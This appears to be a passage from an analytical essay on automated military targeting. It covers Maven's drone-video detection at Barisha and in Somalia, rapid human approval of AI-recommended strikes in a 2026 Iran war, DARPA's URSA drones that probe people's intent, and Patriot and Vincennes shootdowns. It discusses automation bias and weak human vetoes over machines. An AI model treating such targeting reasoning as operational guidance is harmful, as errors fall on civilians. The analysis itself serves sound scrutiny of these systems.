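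The table compares the signs that the military cited with the evidence that NPR gathered.

| Reported sign of hostility | What the military inferred | Evidence against the inference |
|---|---|---|
| The van kept coming after the warning shots | The men had ignored a warning | The driver had seconds to respond, and a retired American general said the natural reaction was to keep going |
| Something exploded when the van was hit | The van carried weapons or explosives | Investigators could not later determine what had exploded, and Barakat says there were no weapons |
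| Initial reports of gunfire from the van | The men had attacked the helicopters | An official wrote in a 2020 email that there had been no shooting from the van |
| The men ran towards the compound with their hands down | They still meant to attack | Barakat says they did not know that Baghdadi or American troops were there |

The troops had reason to be suspicious. They were in the middle of a raid, they had just fought at the same junction, and McKenzie said that militants from outside Islamic State had headed for the scene. Retired general Dana Pittard thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves, but also that the Army should pay the families. But three frightened labourers could easily have done everything in the table that the men actually did.

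The military has published no separate evidence that the men belonged to an armed group. An analyst who contributed to the 2020 report recommended a top-secret annex explaining why they counted as belligerents, "if the existing intelligence so supports". Central Command told NPR in 2023 that it had no record of anyone writing the annex. The investigators questioned the truthfulness of NPR's witnesses but never spoke to Barakat. The Zomia Center, a charity that helps victims of military strikes, has receipts showing that he took olives to a press in the days before the attack. The receipts support his account of his work but do not prove that he was a civilian.

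Ryan Goodman, a former legal adviser to the Pentagon, told NPR that the report focused on whether the troops had acted reasonably given the information they had, and did not properly assess whether they had mistaken civilians for combatants. In 2023 Central Command still had no plans to reassess the case, but the Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting and pressure from members of Congress (NPR, 2024). According to Shabibi, the Pentagon never released the results.

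### How Maven detected objects

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than people could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Manson describes five people staring at drone feeds all day and still missing a lot. The programme's first task was to pick out objects on the screen. She compares it to a demonstration in which commercial software labels things in a James Bond motorcycle chase as "motorbike", "vehicle", "basket" and "marketplace".

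To build such a program, people label objects in many images, and the software learns which patterns go with which label. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. Maven's first models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Once installed, they examined new video frame by frame and marked anything that resembled the people or vehicles in the training images.

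Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), why the first users hated Maven's software. It assessed every frame separately, so it might detect a car in one frame and lose it in the next, and its marks flickered on and off. It also marked everything it could. Analysts in Somalia soon stopped using it, until Maven sent someone who knew their work to help them adjust it. One question was whether to draw a box around a person or cover them with a coloured blob, which could hide a weapon on the shoulder.

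The software won over some sceptics when, during a live raid, it found a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). Performance also depended heavily on the background. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Analysts working in a new country therefore had good reason to check every detection.

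Early users generally saw the marks in the program they already used to watch drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence on one map, was still in development in 2019, and the Army began testing it for targeting only in 2020. At Barisha, the software therefore probably put a mark on a video screen that someone had to notice and report to the ground commander.

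### From a vehicle to a threat

Nobody disputes that a van was on the road. If Manson's account is right and the van was the vehicle in question, the software detected it better than the people watching did. According to the known descriptions, Maven's early software labelled objects but did not judge their intent. The commander who called in the attack and the helicopter crew judged whether the van was a threat. The crew interpreted the van's movement after the warning shots and the men's flight after the first hit.

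A detector that marks every vehicle is as likely to mark a labourer's van as a fighter's truck, so its mark has a likelihood ratio of 1 for hostility and should not change the odds that a vehicle is hostile. The mark could still have influenced the people who received it, because a vehicle that suddenly appears during a raid may seem to have been avoiding observation. The van appeared suddenly because of where the American cameras were pointing, not because of anything the driver had done. Nobody has published what the commander heard about the van or whether he knew that software had found it, so this influence is possible but unproven.

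Better detection can also lead to more civilian deaths, even if the software makes no errors. Suppose 200 harmless vehicles pass near raids over several years, observers notice half of them, and troops wrongly judge 5% of that half to be hostile. The troops would attack five harmless vehicles. If software detected all 200 and the troops judged them no more accurately, they would attack ten. They would also find twice as many real attackers, so a commander might still want the software.

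Earlier detection might also improve troops' judgement, since they could warn a driver from farther away. If the extra time cut the share of wrong judgements from 5% to 2%, the troops would attack four harmless vehicles instead of five, even though they noticed twice as many. The van at Barisha covered 165 metres in full view before anyone warned the driver, so any time gained by detecting it earlier did little to help the men inside.

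A member of the Maven team, quoted by Kraus, uses the Kabul strike to argue the opposite. The military did not use Maven there, and he claims that the ten people killed would be alive if the programme had not been delayed. Marking the car would have changed nothing because the strike cell had already found it, but software that marked the children in the courtyard might have changed the outcome.

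### Somalia before and after Maven

One raid cannot show whether such software raises or lowers civilian deaths overall. Shabibi tried to find out from the record in Somalia. Maven's software arrived there in December 2017, at Baledogle, an air base used by American special forces. Manson told Hendrix that the Maven team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers".

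Airwars, based in Britain, has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Its analysis, also published as The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

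| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the extra deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven could still have contributed to those deaths, because the programme was meant to find more targets, faster. The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker, because only about nine strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second reportedly harmed civilians. If the risk per strike had not changed,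 chance alone would produce a difference of this size about one time in four or five.

The change in strike rules is a stronger objection to blaming Maven. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirement that commanders be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each change could raise the number of strikes or the danger of each one. About nine months of the first period and all of the second fell under the looser rules.

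The timing of the increase also suggests that the rules contributed to it. The War Horse, an American newsroom that covers the military, reports an Airwars count of 19 strikes in 2016. If that count uses the same criteria as the new analysis, about 45 of the 64 strikes before Maven's arrival were in 2017, minus any in the last weeks of 2015. In that case, the yearly pace had more than doubled before the software was in place. It rose again afterwards, to about 76 a year, and Maven could have contributed to that second rise. But the special operators in Somalia had disconnected the early software, and Kraus quotes Manson's remark that it "may as well have been in a closet". Maven therefore influenced no decisions there for part of the second period.

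The counts are uncertain too. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties. The number of American strikes is also hard to establish, because other forces were bombing the same country. A United Nations analysis of 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, reported by Horn Diplomat, found that only 14 had American support. Airwars attributes 64 strikes to the United States over a similar period. Changes in how well local people could report deaths would also affect the comparison.

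A convincing test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about the technology's role without a large enough sample. Shabibi is right that the data contain no evidence that AI reduced harm, but the data don't rule it out either, because strikes under the looser rules might have killed even more people without the software. Palantir, which joined the programme after its start in Somalia, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali figures do not support that claim.

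### Human approval in the war with Iran

By 2026 Maven had grown from a detector of objects in drone video into the system American commands use to organise much of their targeting. Central Command said it hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total had reached 13,000 after a month. Central Command has confirmed that it uses AI tools and said they can in some cases cut processes from hours or days to seconds. It did not name the tools, but Manson's reporting identified the Maven Smart System and Claude, Anthropic's language model. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says Maven was behind almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

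A person still approves the targets. A thousand targets in a day means one every 86 seconds, but we can't tell from this how long anyone spent checking each target, because planners can prepare targets months ahead and many teams can work at once. Some statements about the system's capacity are more worrying. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that ran Maven, said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and he praised a 20-person team for outperforming the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. An officer quoted in Manson's book used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession.

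That is one officer's description, and it does not establish how approvals worked in Iran. Nobody knows how often approvers there rejected a recommendation or how often those rejections were correct, so nobody can calculate how much evidence a human approval added.

Early reports blamed outdated intelligence for the strike on the school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Maven's exact role remains in question. If old data were the cause, a human check would have helped only by drawing on newer data. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir has since changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

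Another case became public in September. American forces in the Middle East had prepared to board a Chinese ship that they believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's sources said this belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI, and that military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One source thought the incident had almost started a war. Keating calls it an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but the public account does not explain how the analyst used the AI or how the error was found. The analyst may have trusted a false output or misread a correct one. Someone caught the error before the boarding, so at least one later check worked, but dangerously late.

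Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that even before AI the military had bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems in Iran had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may not have been able to keep up. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. These informed judgements describe a risk but do not identify a particular strike that a slower or better-informed approver would have stopped.

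The military may not be able to identify one from its own records either. In February 2024 an American strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. American forces struck more than 85 targets that night, which Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped to find. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked whether AI had contributed to his death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology used to choose the target.

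## DARPA's URSA programme: robots that look for hostile intent

Maven's early software labelled vehicles and left people to judge whether anyone in them was hostile. In 2018 DARPA announced Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), a programme to have machines collect evidence for that judgement. DARPA's *URSA* describes autonomous systems, supervised by soldiers, that would find hostile people in a city and positively identify them before any American troops come near. Soldiers now do this on foot patrol, which takes many of them and exposes them to attack. People would still decide whether to step up or scale back the response to a possible threat.

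Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who ran the programme, modelled it on military checkpoints. In the Nextgov/FCW interview *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*, he described soldiers with 15 seconds to decide whether a van approaching at 55 mph is full of explosives or children. Soldiers also use each warning to test how the driver responds, and URSA would run such tests earlier and farther away. Root hoped to give soldiers "a folder of information" about a person before they met.

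### Testing a suspicion

DARPA illustrated the method with an imaginary case near an overseas base. Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) reproduces the example. The innocent explanations in the table are not part of DARPA's example.

| What the system does | What it observes | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sensor watches a junction | Someone walks towards the base, off the usual footpaths | A short cut |
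| A drone gives a spoken warning | The person runs into a building | Fear of the drone |
| The software looks for the same person again | Someone leaves by a door at the other end and heads for the restricted area | A way home, or a different person |
| A second drone sets off a flash-bang at a safe distance and gives a sterner warning | The person's gait and direction don't change | Deafness, or a language the person doesn't speak |
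| A third drone flies in front of the person and shines an eye-safe laser dot | Still no change | Shock, or an urgent errand |
| URSA alerts the supervisor | A summary of the warnings, the responses and the person's location | |

A provocation helps only if attackers and innocent people respond to it differently. Somebody taking a short cut should turn back when a drone tells him to, but an attacker might not. A person who didn't hear or understand the warning would also keep walking, so the system tries another signal. After each response it has to reassess every explanation, including the harmless ones.

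The sequence also depends on the software recognising the same person twice. If it confuses the man who ran into the building with a resident who leaves by the other door, it assigns the first man's record to the resident, whose ordinary walk down the street then looks like persistence.

### How the clues add up

DARPA wanted software that combines evidence from several sources over time. Suppose that one person in 10,000 near the base is an attacker, that attackers ignore every signal, and that one innocent person in ten ignores any given signal. The odds that a person is an attacker start at 1 to 9,999, and each ignored signal multiplies them by ten because an attacker is ten times as likely to ignore it. After three ignored signals, the odds are 1,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 9%. A fourth raises the probability to about 50%, which still leaves the supervisor unsure whether the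 person is an attacker.

This multiplication is correct only if the signals are independent, and Ahmadi's errands in Kabul were not independent. Suppose instead that one innocent person in 100 ignores every signal, because he is deaf, panicking or running to an injured child, and that the others ignore each signal about one time in 11. One innocent person in ten still ignores any single signal, so each signal looks as informative as before when tested alone.

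| Signals ignored | Probability of an attacker if the signals are independent | Probability if 1 innocent person in 100 ignores everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 91% | 1% |

The 10,000 people now include one attacker and about 100 innocent people who won't turn back however often they are warned. Repeated warnings can't separate the attacker from those 100, so the probability that any one of the people who remain is the attacker never rises above about 1%. A different kind of evidence, such as information from a gate guard who knows the man, would help more than a sixth warning. Root overlooked this when he said that, after people had been given every chance to leave, "Anyone left would then have hostile intent." Later in the interview he acknowledged that someone who stays outside might have a very good reason.

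### Reactions that the drone causes

Some responses that look hostile can be evidence of innocence. Root said that in real interrogations the angry suspects are often the innocent ones, and that somebody having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone. Suppose that 60% of innocent people react angrily but only 20% of attackers do, because attackers want to avoid attention. Anger then has a likelihood ratio of one third. If three independent ten-to-one clues have put the probability that someone is an attacker at 9%, anger should lower it to about 3%. A system that counts anger as a fourth ten-to-one clue raises it to 50% instead. Running away is ambiguous too, because a talking drone can frighten civilians as much as attackers.

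DARPA acknowledged the problem in October 2020, in the notice for a small related project called Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality (NEED). The Sociable's *Pentagon wants autonomous surveillance vehicles that can distinguish friend from foe* quotes DARPA's warning that even "an audio hail" changes local people's behaviour for the worse, "increasing the chance of false positives". In DARPA's example two years earlier, a drone began by issuing a spoken warning.

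The effect can spread beyond the person the drone stops. If drones regularly shout at people and set off flash-bangs, the neighbours may learn to run whenever one appears, and the reactions engineers measured in early trials will no longer apply. Root had recognised this danger, saying, "We could absolutely make the situation worse."

According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*, DARPA wanted NEED to produce a library of actions that autonomous vehicles could take to test people's intent without raising tension, and limited each award to $1 million. Route Fifty (2020) reports that applicants first had to describe ten such actions and the responses they expected. In one example, a vehicle blocks the view of a person loitering near a base. Someone spying on the base would move to keep watching, while someone waiting for a bus would stay seated.

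But people waiting for a bus may also move to see whether it is coming. If 90% of spies and 30% of passengers move, the test has a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a spy would have to move in nine independent tests of that strength before the chance rose above 50%. Gentle probes may distort behaviour less, but they do not necessarily provide strong evidence.

The NEED notice said that threats were too rare for software to find accurately by passive watching, and called human inference, despite its biases, "our most reliable method". DARPA planned to measure how much the robots improved on an unaided person, both at detecting threats and at clearing harmless people, but set no accuracy target. The comparison can show whether the robots help, but because threats are so rare, most alarms may still be false even after a real improvement.

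### What the contractors built and tested

Nextgov/FCW lists four companies with contracts for URSA's first phase, worth $22.6 million in total: Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems, SRI International and Soar Technology (SoarTech). Kitware, a software company on SoarTech's team, counts only three teams. Root had expected about two to continue, but Kitware reports that DARPA chose only SoarTech's. The team combined fixed cameras with cameras on drones and ground robots. Kitware had to detect people, recognise them when they reappeared and classify what they were doing. The team planned field tests from 2020 to spring 2022.

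Ravenswood Solutions, a contractor that helped run tests, screened 150 role players to act as hostile or harmless people and react to the system's probes. Its staff tracked and filmed them in real time and surveyed them about their encounters with the robots. In April 2023 senior military police officers watched a demonstration. Colonel Jonathan Bennett, one of them, wrote that they were "highly impressed" and were discussing further tests in training exercises. They were considering the technology for tasks such as detention and guarding an area.

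None of these accounts gives a detection or false-alarm probability, and the officers' good impression can't replace those figures. Ravenswood did record who was a threat and who was not, which is the information needed to calculate both.

Role players are also a poor substitute for frightened residents because they know the drone won't hurt them. If they react according to a script, the test mainly measures whether the software recognises that script. Even a perfect result would prove little. If 140 of the 150 played harmless people and the system flagged none of them in a run, its false-alarm probability could still be about 2%. On a street with one attacker in 10,000 people, that would mean about 200 false alarms for every attacker.

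### Ethics advisers before engineers

DARPA consulted ethicists before hiring any contractors. Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) suggests this was the new part of URSA. A panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and academics met every quarter and gave written technical guidance. Root called the early advice "absolutely essential", but in the two interviews he did not name any feature it had changed.

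Root described using autonomy while suspicion is low and bringing in a person as it rises. This keeps decisions about force with humans, but the machine deals with the people least likely to be hostile. If sensors flag one passer-by in 100, drones will approach about 100 innocent people for every attacker. Root told Nextgov/FCW that "at no point is the autonomy doing this on its own", but in DARPA's example the system alerts the supervisor only after three drones have approached the person, using two warnings and a flash-bang.

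Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who advised the programme, was comfortable with automation that presents facts but less so with automation that makes judgements. By that standard, a supervisor should receive a list of what the person did, not a suspicion score. Root said the contractors "just want a number". A list lets the supervisor check whether five ignored warnings had the same innocent cause, which a score can hide, although the software still selects what goes on the list.

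The supervisor also needs facts that count against a threat. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical operator in a reconnaissance vehicle who asks for clarification when an AI assistant predicts a growing threat. The assistant later reports that an enemy convoy has passed certain coordinates and is now a valid target, and a drone reports wounded soldiers. The laws of war protect soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight, so the drone's report may matter more than the label "valid target".

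DARPA's advisers could influence designs, but the agency's first visiting scholar on ethical, legal and societal questions wrote in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that nobody there was legally liable for choices about new military technology, and that nobody should be. The scholar aimed to encourage moral accountability during design instead. DARPA has also set up a programme called ASIMOV, which has its own advisory group, to develop benchmarks for how well autonomous systems adhere to military values.

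### Can a machine judge intent?

A suspicion score could also guide a weapon. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) describes a separate programme for urban drones with lethal and non-lethal capabilities. The drones would escalate force among civilians according to the level of hostilities and the confidence that a person was doing something wrong. The entry does not mention URSA, which left decisions about force to people.

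In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that decisions to fire should stay with people in close combat on the ground. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Afghan mountains, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gunners confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

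Ramos concludes that machines lack judgement, which more data or computing power will not supply. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers use context and social cues to work out which, whereas software compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler.

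Ramos's own story also supports the other side, because he judged wrongly despite having elite troops, air support and radios. The intercepts may have led the snipers to expect an enemy, and the gunners may have seen the same movement as the snipers, so the three reports were perhaps little better evidence than one. Ramos grants that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He objects to letting software make the decision, which URSA's design did not do. The best reply in his favour is that a person can ask what the evidence leaves out and can answer for the result. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

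Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he doesn't claim they would be perfect. A soldier who is unsure may fire because waiting could get him killed. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the evidence is better, even if it is destroyed as a result.

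This argument holds even if a machine can't detect intent. If only robots had stood at an Iraqi checkpoint, a missed bomb might have destroyed nothing but equipment, and the army could have demanded much stronger evidence before anyone shot a driver. The advantage shrinks when soldiers or civilians are close behind the robot. It also comes from keeping soldiers out of danger, which a remotely operated robot would do just as well. Keeping them out of danger is not enough to prevent mistakes, since the strike cell that killed Zemari Ahmadi and his family in Kabul was in no danger from his car.

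Arkin's side can answer that the Kabul cell suffered from confirmation bias, which engineers could try to keep out of a program. They could design it to count related clues only once and to keep innocent explanations in its assessment after eight hours of watching. This would require realistic figures for how attackers and innocent people behave, and none of the accounts of URSA's tests contains them.

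In August 2026 DARPA's *Semantically-Aware ISR* invited companies to develop software that would let small drones detect signs of hostile staging, such as a person loitering or a vehicle stopped in an unusual place. DARPA wrote that object detectors and large vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, are weak at this because the evidence is spread over space and time. It allowed 18 months for a working prototype, so it treats the weakness as fixable. It excluded any system that would make lethal decisions by itself.

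## Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988: crews who could veto the machine

A supervisor in DARPA's URSA programme would have had time to read a summary of a stranger's actions, but soldiers who defend troops against missiles often have about a minute to decide. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen after their equipment wrongly reported incoming missiles. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an airliner and killed all 290 people on board because they believed it was diving to attack, although their equipment was tracking it correctly.

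### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery travels on trucks and consists of a radar, several launchers and a control station where soldiers watch a screen. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the computer calculates the height, speed and course of each object the radar detects. It uses these to distinguish aircraft from various kinds of missile, and displays the result as an icon.

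The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the right code. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because an enemy missile has no transponder but a friendly aircraft may have a broken one.

Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in air defence, describes Patriot's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the more manual of the two, the system cannot fire until a soldier authorises the shot, so a human is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless a soldier stops it, which puts the human "on the loop". Soldiers can also abort a missile in flight.

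Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept great risks. Patriot covers the lower sky, which is full of other aircraft, and Hawley considered its automatic logic too "brittle" for ambiguous cases. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Then, in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which left soldiers too little time to control each step of an interception.

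The Army had good reason to fear misses. A timing error in Patriot's software let through a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). But Hawley thinks the Army came out of the Gulf War with too much faith in the automatic mode. It then cut operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 about the dangers of this kind of automation, and after the 2003 shootings an Army investigator told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

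### The loss of a Tornado

Just before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado bombers were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's account of the incident. As the second Tornado began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. The system sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

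The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. According to FlightGlobal (2004), they were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and their battery had successfully engaged a real ballistic missile the day before, which may have strengthened their trust in the system.

The board thought Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were much too broad. Programmers had based them on the many models available worldwide, not on the threat from Iraq, and a Tornado descending to land met the criteria.

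The aircraft did not identify itself because its transponder had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and no cockpit warning alerted the crew to it. Ground staff had tested Mode 4, the encrypted signal, before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that the transponder responded at any point during the mission. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, and the board thought this made the accident more likely. But if a power failure disabled the whole transponder, loading the codes would not have helped.

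The unanswered IFF signal was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the computer already counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A crew that took it as confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice.

A wider picture of the airspace might have saved the Tornado. Battalion headquarters normally provides one, but this battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, considers it unlikely that they could have checked the track that way in time. The board called the battery's operation "autonomous" because it lacked its usual links, not because it fired without people.

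Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but did not focus on false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

### An F-16 and an F/A-18

A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. Like the crew in Kuwait, the pilot mistook friendly forces for the enemy. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and disabled the battery without injuring anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

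After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned them to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order amounted to permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptors searched for the missile with their own seekers, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

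The standby rule gave people a veto, but the director unintentionally gave it up. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending in 2003. Data from other sensors supported eight of the interceptions, and the panel judged the ninth a probable success. Critics had reason to be wary of such figures because, according to the Los Angeles Times, the Army claimed 45 interceptions in 1991 and later cut the number to 24, while a congressional study found good evidence for four at most.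 The supporting sensor data makes the 2003 figure more credible, although the Iraqi missiles were also slower than in 1991.

Adding the two friendly aircraft makes 11 engagements, nine of them against real missiles, for a positive predictive value of about 82%. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. That would be an excellent false-alarm probability for most detectors. But up to 62 Patriot units were deployed, 40 American and 22 from four other countries, and the panel put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

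The 82% also combines categories that differed in how often alarms were real. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and the Tornado was the only target that the inquiries describe Patriot engaging as an anti-radiation missile. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so the base rate for this category was close to zero and almost any alarm in it would be false. The crew could not have known in the first days that Iraq's air force would stay on the ground, but their commanders, who controlled the airspace, could still have required stronger evidence before anyone fired.

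The panel found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. If it had failed on one friendly flight in 100, about 410 friendly flights would have failed to answer, compared with nine enemy missiles. The panel wanted the military to fix Mode 4 and give returning aircraft safe corridors, and was puzzled that the fault had lasted so long. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, suggested that IFF lacked the status of expensive, highly visible programmes, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

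### Why it happened and what changed

The explanations differ mainly over how much the crews' situation was to blame and how much Patriot itself was. The Defense Science Board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. Raytheon, which built Patriot, emphasised the panel's finding that poor identification and information-sharing were problems beyond its own system.

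Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told MIT Technology Review that neighbouring batteries might have picked up each other's radar signals. He also suspected a fault in the interceptors' homing, because they had changed course significantly to reach the friendly jets. Interference fits the F/A-18 case well, but Ding notes that it does not explain the Tornado case.

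Ding traces the errors to the way the Army bought software. Engineers worked through a fixed sequence of steps, and operators tested the result near the end, when a redesign would have cost too much. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better, because they would still have lacked the time and information to overrule the computer. Hawley agrees about the software but emphasizes expertise more. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

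After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Waiting for permission would often have left too little time to stop a ballistic missile, but no more came. The Army later added oversight to firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that soldiers still did not stay in the job long enough to become truly proficient, and that similar errors still occurred when tests did not follow the script.

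The commander of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The RAF planned to put new IFF equipment in all its Tornado GR4s by 2007.

### The Vincennes and a climbing airliner

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that can track many targets at once. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military jets. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's recordings with what the crew remembered.

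| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Recorded altitude | On board the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The crew are treating the aircraft as unknown and possibly hostile |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer says it may be an airliner |
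| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Reports of falling altitude begin soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |

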